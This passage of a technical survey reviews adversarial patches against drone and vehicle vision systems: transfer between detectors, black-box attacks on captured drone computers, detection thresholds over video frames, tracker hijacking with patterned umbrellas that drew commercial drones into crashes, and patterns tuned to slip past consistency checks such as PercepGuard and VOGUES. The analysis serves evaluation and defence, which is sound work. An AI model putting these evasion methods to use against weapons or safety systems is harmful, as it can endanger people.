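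At 60 degrees from the vertical, the patch appears half as wide and a quarter as deep as it does from directly overhead, so it covers an eighth as many pixels. The car looks smaller too, but its doors, windows and wheels come into view. SegFormer-B0 missed 29 percent of patched vehicles within 10 degrees of the vertical, 7 percent at 30 to 40 degrees, and none beyond 60.

Lighting had a smaller effect in both studies that varied it. Du's roof patches worked in sun and shade, and Shrestha's success rates stayed between 11 and 17 percent in the morning, at midday and in the evening. But Woo and Lee acknowledge that their weather tests left out moving shadows from trees and buildings. Designers usually simulate a uniform change in brightness, but a hard shadow across half the patch changes the contrast between its parts, which could weaken the patch much more.

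Enlarging the patch, up to the size of the roof, helps with most of these problems because the patch covers more of the vehicle and can use coarser blocks, which a camera can still resolve from a greater height. It helps little against a drone that approaches at a low angle. From 10 degrees above the horizontal, a roof patch 84 cm deep looks like a band about 15 cm deep above the unpatterned side of the car.

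## Tests on models the designer could not inspect

A patch made using one detector usually works on similar detectors, works less reliably on detectors of a different design, and often fails on commercial products. Published success rates on unseen models range from zero to 100 percent. The rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because researchers apply patches and define success differently.

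### What two detectors have in common

The designer optimises a patch on one model, the surrogate. The patch transfers to the target model if the colours and shapes that strongly affect the surrogate affect the target in much the same way.

Attacks are more likely to transfer between models that share training data. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which attacks transferred better the more the two models' training images overlapped. Nearly all the public detectors in these tests were trained on COCO. Many detectors also share a backbone, the large part of the network that turns an image into features such as edges and textures.

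The head, which turns those features into boxes, varies more. YOLO predicts all its boxes in one pass. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. Deformable DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. A patch may work by suppressing YOLO's objectness score, but other designs may not compute that score, and recent versions of YOLO no longer do.

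The detector's input size and classes also matter. A pattern optimised for images 416 pixels wide appears at a different scale to a detector that takes 640-pixel images. A patch that makes YOLOv2 label a person as a teddy bear can't have that effect on a military detector whose only classes are vehicles and people.

Two early studies got different results on how much these differences matter. Wu and colleagues found that patches made on YOLO transferred well to Faster R-CNN, while patches made on Faster R-CNN had little effect on YOLO. But *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports that patches made on YOLOv2 to hide a car failed on two R-CNN-family detectors. On YOLOv3 they succeeded in only 10.5 to 13.8 percent of cases, though they worked very well from one range of angles.

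### Optimising against several models at once

A designer who doesn't know the target can optimise one pattern against several surrogates, in the hope that whatever fools all of them will fool the next one too. The objective becomes a weighted sum:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\mathcal{L}_k(p,x,t)\big]$$

Here 𝓛_k is the score that model *k* still gives the person, *w_k* is that model's weight, and the average runs over images *x* and simulated conditions *t*, as before.

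The weights matter because a large drop in one model's score can outweigh a poor result on another. Suppose one pattern lowers a person's score to 0.1 on the first model but only to 0.8 on the second, while another pattern lowers it to 0.48 on both. With equal weights of 1, the sums are 0.90 and 0.96, so the computer chooses the first pattern, even though the second model still detects the person. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the sums are 0.52 and 0.48, so it chooses the second pattern, which brings both scores below 0.5. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue, 2026) describes a method that adjusts this balance during optimisation, and reports better transfer than earlier attacks in digital and real-world tests.

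Making a patch on several models doesn't always work better than making it on one. In Wu and colleagues' tests, patches made on several models beat those made on Faster R-CNN alone but did worse than those made on YOLO alone. The choice of surrogate models may matter more than their number. Bayer and colleagues optimised 280 patches on 28 detectors and tested every patch on every detector. Larger models generally produced patches that transferred better, and the large versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 produced the best. Patches made on YOLO-NAS, another model in the YOLO family, were so weak that most other patches worked better against YOLO-NAS than its own did.

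T-SEA needs less computation and uses a single surrogate. It randomly alters the network during optimisation so that the pattern can't depend on one exact set of connections. Several later studies use it for comparison.

### The AdvSerial matrix

Huang and colleagues used a method they call AdvSerial to create the patterned clothes they filmed from a pole. They made versions of the pattern for different detectors and tested each version on the other detectors. The resulting grid of success rates is called a transfer matrix.

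Patterns transferred well within the YOLO family. A pattern made on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87.05 percent of cases. Patterns made on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 3.81 to 29.90 percent of cases, and against Deformable DETR in 16.19 to 61.90 percent. A pattern made on Deformable DETR succeeded against the YOLO models in 74.10 to 74.67 percent of cases.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in heads and training objectives. A comparison of two of their detectors supports this. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR both had a ResNet-50 backbone and were trained on COCO, yet the best YOLO pattern was twice as effective on one as on the other. The strong result for Deformable DETR may not hold for transformers in general, since Bayer and colleagues found that patches made on RT-DETR, a different transformer detector, transferred poorly to YOLO models.

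A designer who has to guess the target needs to know the average success over the possible detectors and the worst case:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j,\qquad s_{\min}=\min_j s_j$$

*s_j* is the success rate on detector *j*, and *m* is the number of detectors, all treated as equally likely. Huang and colleagues' results for the pattern made on YOLOv2 also cover three newer models. The success rate here is the share of people the detector missed. The last column shows each rate divided by the rate on YOLOv2, which *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the transfer rate.

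| Detector | Success rate | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 89.7% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.2% | 88% |
| YOLOv8n | 36.2% | 40% |
| YOLOv10n | 33.0% | 37% |
| YOLOv12n | 7.6% | 8% |

Over the four unseen detectors, the average is 39 percent and the worst case is 7.6 percent. But the figure for Faster R-CNN conflicts with the matrix, where no YOLO pattern exceeded 29.90 percent on that detector. Replacing that figure with 29.90 percent lowers the average to 27 percent. Replacing it with 3.81 percent, the lowest value in the matrix, lowers the average to 20 percent and the worst case to 3.8 percent.

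Even the 7.6 percent miss rate on YOLOv12n may have little to do with the pattern. The same detector missed between 1.7 and 7.4 percent of people wearing seven older designs, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often it missed people wearing plain garments as a control.

An army that expects thousands of encounters with many kinds of drone might care about the pattern's average success rate across detectors, but a soldier facing one drone depends on its success rate against that drone's detector. If that detector resembled YOLOv12n, the pattern would hardly help him.

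### Why other studies report better transfer

Yan and colleagues claim that TriPatch, the method behind their 24 cm printed patch, transfers strongly across architectures. They made patches on eight detectors and pasted them into photographs of people. Patches made on seven YOLO models lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 100 to 32–44 on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and to 14–24 on COCO. Patches made on Faster R-CNN itself lowered it to 28 on INRIA and 8 on COCO.

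These figures treat the columns of the paper's results table as the targets, following its text, although the table's labels indicate the rows. The text is more plausible because, if it is right, YOLOv2 is the weakest detector against every patch on INRIA and Faster R-CNN is among the strongest. That broadly matches the paper's tests of other people's patches on the same photographs.

The five studies with the most extensive transfer results used quite different tests, all of them digital:

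| Study | People in the test | Pattern | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Rendered, seen from above | Most of the body | Share of people missed or badly boxed | Plain and random, on two detectors |
| Yan and colleagues | Photographs | Square patch | mAP | None reported |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Rendered | All clothing | Strict AP | Random, same colours |
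| Bayer and colleagues | Photographs | Square patch | mAP | Noise and grey |
| Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Photographs | Square patch | mAP and two success rates | None reported |

Some of Yan and colleagues' results on COCO may be due to the patches covering part of the body. Bayer and colleagues found that squares of noise hardly affected detectors on INRIA but lowered mAP much more on COCO, where the scenes are more complex. They also found that all 28 detectors were sensitive to mid-grey squares, perhaps because developers often pad training images with that colour. A plain grey patch may therefore not be a neutral control.

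In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao and colleagues show how mAP can exaggerate an attack. mAP falls sharply when a patch breaks one accurate box into several small ones, although a car would still brake for the person. They therefore count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no box touching them. A T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 100 to 32 but succeeded in only 36 percent of images by the stricter count. This count is also biased, since missing one person in a crowd is enough for the attack to count as a success.

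The choice of measure doesn't explain all of the difference, though. Cao and colleagues also report the share of individual people missed or badly boxed, which is close to Huang and colleagues' definition. By that measure, patches they made on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 35 to 54 percent of cases, well above the 4 to 30 percent in the AdvSerial matrix.

Both teams also tested the same T-SEA patch, made on YOLOv2, so the effect of the test can be separated from that of the pattern. Against YOLOv2, the patch succeeded in 73 percent of cases when Cao and colleagues pasted it flat onto photographs, and in 46 percent when Huang and colleagues wrapped it around rendered bodies. Against Faster R-CNN, the figures were 32 and 23 percent. The more realistic body and viewing angle thus lowered the patch's success rate by 27 percentage points on the detector it was made for. Yan and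 colleagues' results for pasted patches don't reflect that loss, and their physical results, broken down by distance and angle, don't show whether the printed patches transfer to other models.

The camouflage patterns from Fraunhofer IOSB transferred well to other models. The researchers optimised the patterns on one version of YOLOv10 and tested them on models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. On a scale from 0 to 1, average precision was a mean of 0.37 lower than with random patterns in the same colours, which are a good control. The drop was 0.18 for the large YOLOv9e and 0.51 for YOLOv10s. Some of the smallest models lost less than larger ones, partly because they had scored about 0.2 lower to begin with.

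YOLOv12n lost a substantial 0.27 in this test, whereas Huang and colleagues' pattern barely affected it. The different measures may explain part of this gap, but the choice of surrogate probably matters too. The Fraunhofer surrogate, YOLOv10, appeared a year before YOLOv12, while Huang and colleagues' surrogate, YOLOv2, appeared eight years before it. The Fraunhofer result is therefore good evidence of transfer between recent YOLO models. The test included no detector outside the YOLO family, and the researchers urge caution because they used only one surrogate.

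### Recent detectors and vision-language models

Patterns designed to fool older detectors seem to have very little effect on newer models. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven recent models on 41 photographs of people wearing shirts printed with these patterns. Nine models found every wearer, and the other two found at least 95 percent.

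Their list includes open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects named in a written description, and small vision-language models, which answer written requests about an image and can give the coordinates of a box. The researchers then used full access to each model to make a new patch for it, and pasted the patch digitally onto people. They counted failures only in images where the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size.

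| Type of model | Models tested | Failure rate, familiar kinds of image | Failure rate, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors with fixed classes | 3 | 62–78% | 39–86% |
| Open-vocabulary detectors | 3 | 18–64% | 25–62% |
| Vision-language models | 5 | 9–58% | 6–40% |

These white-box results don't measure transfer between models, but they show that replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't reliably remove the weakness. The same model's failure rate can also change a lot with the scenery. On street scenes from a moving vehicle, the failure rate dropped from 55 to 15 percent for PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, and rose from 78 to 86 percent for the detector YOLO11s.

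A detector can miss the person and still draw a box. In the street scenes, the smaller version of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, failed in 62 percent of cases but drew no box in only 9 percent. In the other failures, it drew a box around the patch or somewhere else, and a weapon could still steer toward that box.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed for detectors built on convolutional networks, which are older than transformers, fooled transformer classifiers in 40.04 to 99.97 percent of cases. The experiment had no random patches for comparison, and classifiers are easier to fool than detectors.

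### Secret software in commercial cars

Traffic-sign recognition in ordinary cars is probably the closest public equivalent to a weapon's secret software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the software, with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and ran each combination of attack, surrogate, sign and car three times.

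Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the attacks' inventors tested them on unseen research models. Those earlier results poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with a published transfer rate of 89.8 percent failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9 percent produced one of the two successes.

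Wang and colleagues identify a design feature that may explain much of the gap. Three of the four cars remembered a sign, together with its location, until they had driven past it. The researchers uncovered a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on, and these cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If the moments are independent, the chances are

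$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)$$

where *h_i* is the chance of hiding the sign at moment *i*, and *a_i* is the chance of creating a false one. A sticker that hides a sign 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of doing so at ten moments in a row. A false sign that fools the system only 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even with full access to the model.

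Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car had none and every attack on it failed too. The test may also have favoured the cars. They drove at 5 miles per hour, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres and had far more chances to detect the sign than at normal speed.

By contrast, the older *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, even though the designers had no access to its model. This result and Wang and colleagues' two successes suggest that a product whose model is secret can still be completely vulnerable to a particular pattern, but the designer can't tell which pattern will work without testing it on the product.

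### How much secrecy protects a weapon

A weapon's developer can keep the network, its classes and its confidence threshold secret. The developer can also change them with a software update, but the pattern on a uniform or painted vehicle stays the same until someone replaces it. The old shirts failed on all eleven recent models, which suggests that a pattern can go out of date quickly.

Retraining a detector does not reliably protect it from patches. Wu and colleagues found that their patches transferred well to retrained versions of the same detectors. Retraining on combat footage with a new list of classes would change a model more, but none of these studies tested a patch on a model retrained that way.

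A developer can also train a detector to resist known patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tests patches made on such hardened detectors against 21 ordinary YOLO models. Patches made after repeated rounds of hardening often worked less well on the ordinary models, perhaps because the hardened detectors responded differently from them. But in some of the tests, patches from an early round did more damage than the original ones. A patch designed for a hardened weapon may therefore work worse, or better, on an unhardened one.

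The reuse of public models, such as the YOLOv5 network reported in the Russian V2U, helps the designer. As the AdvSerial matrix shows, he can expect a patch to transfer much better if he guesses the right model family.

A captured weapon can help even more, because readable weights would allow a white-box attack. Even if the weights can't be read, a working computer could still be useful if it accepts images and reveals its scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only such scores. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* describes another method, which needed about 6,000 queries per patch. That is a modest number to run on a captured computer, but a drone in flight does not reveal its scores to its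 target. The public accounts of captured drones do not describe anyone attempting this.

If *q* is the probability that the designer has identified the right model, his expected success is

$$E=q\,s_{\text{known}}+(1-q)\,s_{\text{unknown}}$$

Huang and colleagues' YOLOv2 pattern succeeds about 90 percent of the time against YOLOv2 and, by the more cautious figure, 27 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN. A designer who is 80 percent sure that the target uses YOLOv2 can then expect 77 percent success, and one who is 20 percent sure can expect 39 percent. These figures are based on simulation and would probably be lower with real cloth.

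On this evidence, keeping a model secret makes patches unreliable but does not make a weapon immune to them. Secrecy protects a force best when its drones run several unrelated models, because a patch designed using one captured drone may not work on the others. It protects a large fleet much less when every drone runs the same slightly modified public detector, since an enemy who captured one computer could design patches against them all.

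## Tests over many frames and on drones that follow a target

A patch that hides someone in most frames of a video may not hide them from a weapon, because the camera supplies many frames a second and the software may need only a few detections to act. Whether the patch works depends largely on how many detections the software requires and whether the frames in which it misses the person come in long runs. Once a drone has locked on to a target, the patch also has to fool the tracker. A patterned umbrella has fooled the trackers on three consumer drones, but from much closer than most weapons are when they lock on.

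### Can a pattern survive a moving camera?

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that printed patterns posed little danger to self-driving cars. A car's camera views a stop sign from many distances and angles, and they held that a pattern fools the detector from only a few of them.

Researchers altered photographs of stop signs until the YOLO detector missed the signs, then printed the images on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their strongest pattern hid every sign in the digital images. On paper at 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29 percent of the altered signs and 65 percent of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones, so the pattern had lost its effect.

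However, the team had optimised each pattern for a single view, and YOLO struggled at 1.5 metres even with ordinary signs. A coarser pattern, which they had made to fool a traffic-sign classifier, even did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) replied the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced expectation over transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle whose shell carried a pattern made this way and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. The classifier labelled a patterned baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised it in ten. It recognised the unpatterned turtle and baseball every time.

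This showed that a pattern could still work after a change of view, but only against a classifier. In October the Illinois group responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which tested signs that another team had made to fool a classifier. The signs fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN. The group pointed out that a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign first and places its box a little differently each time. They wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of a pattern that could fool a detector under such varied conditions.

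By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made patterns that fooled both detectors they tested, including as physical objects, though only with large changes to the sign (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). The next year, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that made a detector miss stop signs at varying distances and angles, and *ShapeShifter* (2018) did much the same to Faster R-CNN with conspicuous patterns. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, note that the December 2017 patterns failed in most frames of real video, and that some of the later ones worked only indoors or from few angles. They also cite a team that reached a success rate of about 70 percent from a car driving at up to 30 km/h.

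So movement alone does not defeat a pattern, and the Illinois group was wrong about that. Their observation about scale has held up much better. The patches in the desert trial failed as the group predicted, working in close-up photographs but never from the air.

### How many detections are enough

Suppose a patch leaves the detector a 10 percent chance of finding its wearer in each frame, and a drone films the wearer for 30 frames, about one second of video. If the frames are independent, a system that acts on a single detection will find the wearer 96 percent of the time. A more cautious system might divide the 30 frames into six blocks of five and act only when one block contains at least three detections. That system will find the wearer about 5 percent of the time. The general formulas are

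$$P_{\text{one}}=1-(1-q)^n,\qquad P_{k\text{ of }m}=1-\Big[1-\sum_{i=k}^{m}\binom{m}{i}q^{i}(1-q)^{m-i}\Big]^{b}$$

*q* is the chance of a detection in one frame, *n* is the number of frames, and *b* is the number of blocks. Each block has *m* frames, and at least *k* of them must contain a detection. The sum is the chance that one block meets this requirement, which is 0.86 percent in this example. A system that checked every run of five consecutive frames, instead of six separate blocks, would find the wearer roughly twice as often.

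The results change completely if the frames aren't independent:

| How the frames behave | One detection is enough | Three detections in a block of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 96% | 5% |
| The five frames of a block succeed or fail together | 47% | 47% |
| All 30 frames succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

Real video lies between the top and bottom rows. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly the same image, so a detector that misses a person in one will probably miss them in the next. Over a second or so, the person turns, an arm crosses the pattern or the drone comes closer, so the detector's result depends less on the earlier frames. The middle row roughly models this. Compared with independent frames, clustered misses make the patch more effective against the one-detection rule and much less effective against the cautious rule.

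A weapon's developer cannot choose a rule only because it finds the most targets, since the same rule applies to false detections. A rule that requires more detections protects civilians from brief errors, but it also gives a patch a better chance of hiding a soldier. Suppose the software mistakes a farm vehicle for a military truck in 1 percent of independent frames. Over 30 frames, the one-detection rule would make the vehicle a target in 26 percent of encounters, while the three-in-five rule would do so in about one in 17,000.

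Misses do come in runs. In simulated videos, Huang and colleagues found that their patterned clothes hid the wearer from YOLOv2 for a median of about 11 consecutive frames and a maximum of about 29. At 30 frames a second, the longest run lasts just under a second.

Some patterns suppress detection much more steadily than others. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) tracks a detector's confidence through a 327-frame walk. With Hu and colleagues' repeating texture, confidence was fairly low on average but kept swinging between low and high values. With the paper's own pattern, it stayed near zero throughout, though the researchers chose this single sequence as an illustration.

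Cao and colleagues use a better measure for this purpose, the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector misses the person. They filmed from a car that started 20 metres away and drove towards someone with an A4 sheet on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed to find them when it showed the patch. The blank sheet is a good control, but the person stood still and faced the camera, which is the easiest case for a patch.

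### How a tracker starts, keeps and drops a target

Software that follows many objects at once usually builds on a detector. In each frame, the tracker uses each known object's last position and speed to predict where it should be, then pairs the predictions with the detector's new boxes that overlap them enough. It uses each paired box to correct the object's estimated position and speed. A Kalman filter usually makes this correction, giving the new box less weight the noisier the developer expects the detector to be.

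Because detectors make mistakes, the tracker starts a track only after *H* consecutive frames with a detection and drops it only after *R* consecutive frames without one. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for starting a track and 2 seconds for dropping it, which means *H* = 6 and *R* = 60 at 30 frames a second.

With these settings, a patch's task is far easier before the tracker has started a track. If the detector has an independent 50 percent chance of finding the wearer in each frame, the chance that it does so in any particular six consecutive frames is under 2 percent. Six detections in a row would take about four seconds to occur on average. After that, the patch must prevent detection in 60 consecutive frames to make the tracker drop the wearer.

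Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a success rate above 98 percent to erase an object from the tracker, since a single detection in 60 frames preserves the track. That threshold is only a rough guide. If frames are independent, a patch that succeeds 98.3 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of succeeding in every frame of a given run of 60. A patch with a much lower average success rate could still erase the object if it succeeded in 60 consecutive frames.

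Their own attack exploits the tracker's predictions. For a frame or two, the pattern erases the real box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the object and calculates that the object is moving sideways, so its next predictions drift away. When the real box returns, it no longer overlaps the prediction, so the tracker treats it as a new object and ignores it for another six frames. The false track can last for two seconds.

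The team tested this attack on 20 driving clips, with the pattern on the back of a car. The attack took two or three frames on average to succeed, and it almost always succeeded when the pattern worked for three frames in a row. An attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time unless it lasted for the full *R* frames. The whole test was digital, and the computer calculated a new pattern for each attacked frame, whereas a printed patch cannot change between frames. Woo and Lee mention later work that extends printable patches to this kind of tracker.

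A drone whose pilot marks the target may instead use a single-object tracker, which needs no detector once the pilot has drawn a box around the target. The tracker stores a picture of the target, called a template, and in each new frame looks for the best match near the target's last position. If the target is already wearing the pattern when the pilot marks it, the pattern becomes part of the template, and a bold pattern might make the wearer easier to follow.

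*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) reports that digital changes to the search image made single-object trackers on drones drift off their targets, in some examples by the second frame. Someone on the ground cannot edit that image but can disturb it in other ways. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound against drones with stabilised cameras. The attack made a commercial drone's tracker switch targets in 79 percent of trials.

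### From missed frames to missed stops

A missed detection matters only if it changes what the machine does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would change how a self-driving car behaves. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them on a road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and brakes.

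The simulated cars stopped for every sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, even though the most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 percent against YOLOv2 on its own.

That 71.2 percent, an average over the nine distance bands, is mostly an effect of distance. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 did not detect an ordinary stop sign either. An unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66 percent by the same calculation. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The pattern made the sign harder to detect only within 10 metres, and a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop.

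Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's behaviour. The patch has to work between the point where the detector could first find the sign and the point where the car has to brake, and most of what happens outside that stretch is irrelevant. They also noticed that earlier designers had given equal weight to every apparent size of the sign, which is not how a moving camera records it. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is

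$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta\,L\,f}{v\,s^{2}}$$

where *s* is the size of the sign in the image, *L* its real size, *f* the focal length of the lens, *η* the number of frames per second and *v* the speed. Halving the apparent size quadruples the number of frames, because a distant sign grows slowly in the image and a near one grows quickly. Once the team had allowed for both points, the cars ran the sign in about 70 percent of runs, counting only conditions in which they always stopped for an ordinary one.

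The rest of the car still affected the outcome. A car with stronger brakes, for example, can stop in time after a later detection. In one comparison at 35 miles per hour, an original attack made the car miss the stop in 20 percent of runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Xu's patterned T-shirt, which they added digitally to real footage of pedestrians. The original design led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82 percent. There is no figure for a plain shirt for comparison, so some of these collisions may have involved people the detector would have missed anyway.

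The simulator probably made the attacks look weaker than they were. If a detector missed the sign in 60 percent of frames at some distance, the simulator gave each frame at that distance an independent 60 percent chance of a miss. Real misses cluster, which gives a tracker more opportunities to drop the sign.

A weapon also has a critical stretch, from the point where its software can first detect the target to the point where a person or program commits to the attack. A pattern that starts working after that is too late to prevent a lock, so it has to break one.

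### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

The public tests that come closest to an attack on a weapon's tracker used drones that follow people for filming or surveillance. Such a drone estimates distance from the size of the box its tracker draws around the person. When the box shrinks, the control program flies the drone forward until the box is as large as before, as if the person had moved away.

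Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with patterned umbrellas. The person being followed opens the umbrella toward the drone, and the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. The box is then too small, so the drone approaches. It stops when the small region looks as large as the whole person did at the start:

$$\frac{f\,s_u\,r}{d}=\frac{f\,s_h}{d_0}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\lambda\,r\,d_0,\qquad \lambda=\frac{s_u}{s_h}$$

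*d*₀ is the original distance and *d* the final one. *s_h* and *s_u* are the sizes of the person and the umbrella, *r* is the fraction of the umbrella's width that the box covers, and *f* is the focal length. For a person 1.75 metres tall with an umbrella 1.05 metres wide, *λ* is 0.6. If the drone starts at 12 metres and the box covers half the umbrella's width, the drone will end up 3.6 metres from the person. Even a plain umbrella would bring the drone to 7.2 metres if the tracker boxed the whole umbrella, so tests need a plain umbrella as a control.

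A pattern that holds the tracker's box on one fixed region stops drawing the drone closer once that region appears as large as the original box. The team therefore gave some patterns structure at several scales, so that the tracker locks onto smaller and smaller regions as the drone approaches.

They first tested the patterns on recorded video, an "open-loop" test because the drone's movement cannot affect the next frame. A frame counted as a success if the box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence. Any single choice of size and confidence limits would be arbitrary, so they averaged the success rate over many combinations.

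When the attacker had full access to the tracker, the multi-scale patterns averaged 53.6 percent across four trackers. The best result was 78.7 percent, against MixFormer, a recent transformer-based tracker. Photographs of the person, printed on the umbrella as a simple alternative, averaged 36.0 percent. With a person and location that had not been used to make the patterns, the average fell to 34.0 percent for the patterns and 12.6 percent for the photographs.

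The patterns performed much worse on trackers that the team had not used to make them. The multi-scale patterns averaged 4.0 percent and the simpler ones 13.1 percent. The best of the simpler patterns, made on MixFormer, averaged 18.2 percent and looks roughly like a standing person. It may transfer better because any tracker following a person could plausibly lock onto a smaller human figure, while fine structure that affects one tracker may not affect another.

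The next test was "closed-loop", meaning that each movement of the drone changed what the camera recorded next. The team built a drone with a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer from the same family as the module in the Russian V2U, and installed the trackers they had used to make the patterns. For safety, someone carried the drone toward the umbrella instead of flying it, until the box had regained its original size.

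They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every pattern ended within 9 metres every time, but this is a weak result because several of the starting points were already that close. Both multi-scale patterns also ended within half a metre every time, while the four simpler patterns never did.

### Ten flights with each product

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each. They could not inspect the drones' tracking software. The table gives the share of flights that ended within each distance, with a dash where the drone started within that distance. The team counted a flight that ended within half a metre as a crash.

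| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

All these successes came from one umbrella, which had a human-like pattern made on MixFormer. The other patterned umbrellas failed on all three products. The drones did not react to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough to draw them in. Colour and brightness don't explain the result either, because one failed pattern had a very similar brightness distribution.

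A recording from the DJI Mini's remote control supports the proposed mechanism. In it, the tracking box shrinks to a small patch of the umbrella, and the drone then flies forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini's check on the tracker's state.

These flights are the best public evidence that a printed pattern can control a drone whose software is secret, but six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Xie and colleagues also don't report testing the commercial drones with an ordinary photograph of a person on the umbrella. Such a photograph might have worked as well, since the successful pattern looked like a person and the drones may have followed it for that reason rather than because it was optimised.

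### Checks for consistency over time

A patch that works only intermittently leaves traces in the video that software can look for, such as boxes that flicker, jump or change shape. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks on self-driving cars harder but not impossible, and proposed an alarm that goes off when detections in different frames are inconsistent.

Xie and colleagues tested their umbrellas against three newer checks. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the shape and movement of the box over the last ten frames don't fit a pedestrian. VOGUES checks whether the tracker agrees with both a separate person detector and a program that estimates limb positions. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

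| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Patterned umbrella | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern designed against the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

To get past PercepGuard, the researchers gave the false box the proportions of a person. Against VOGUES, they also optimised the pattern so that the other programs found a person in a steady pose. These changes lowered the pattern's score only slightly in most cases. Against MixFormer, it fell from 78.7 percent to 76.8 percent in the PercepGuard version and 69.4 percent in the VOGUES version.

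VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it raised one even more often for an ordinary umbrella. An operator would have to ignore many of its warnings or stop following anyone who opened an umbrella.

The third check, VisionGuard, detects abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. In a simulated flight, the pattern never triggered it, even at settings so sensitive that normal following triggered it. A pattern that pulls the drone in smoothly causes no abrupt changes for such a check to detect, although this test covered only one simulated attack.

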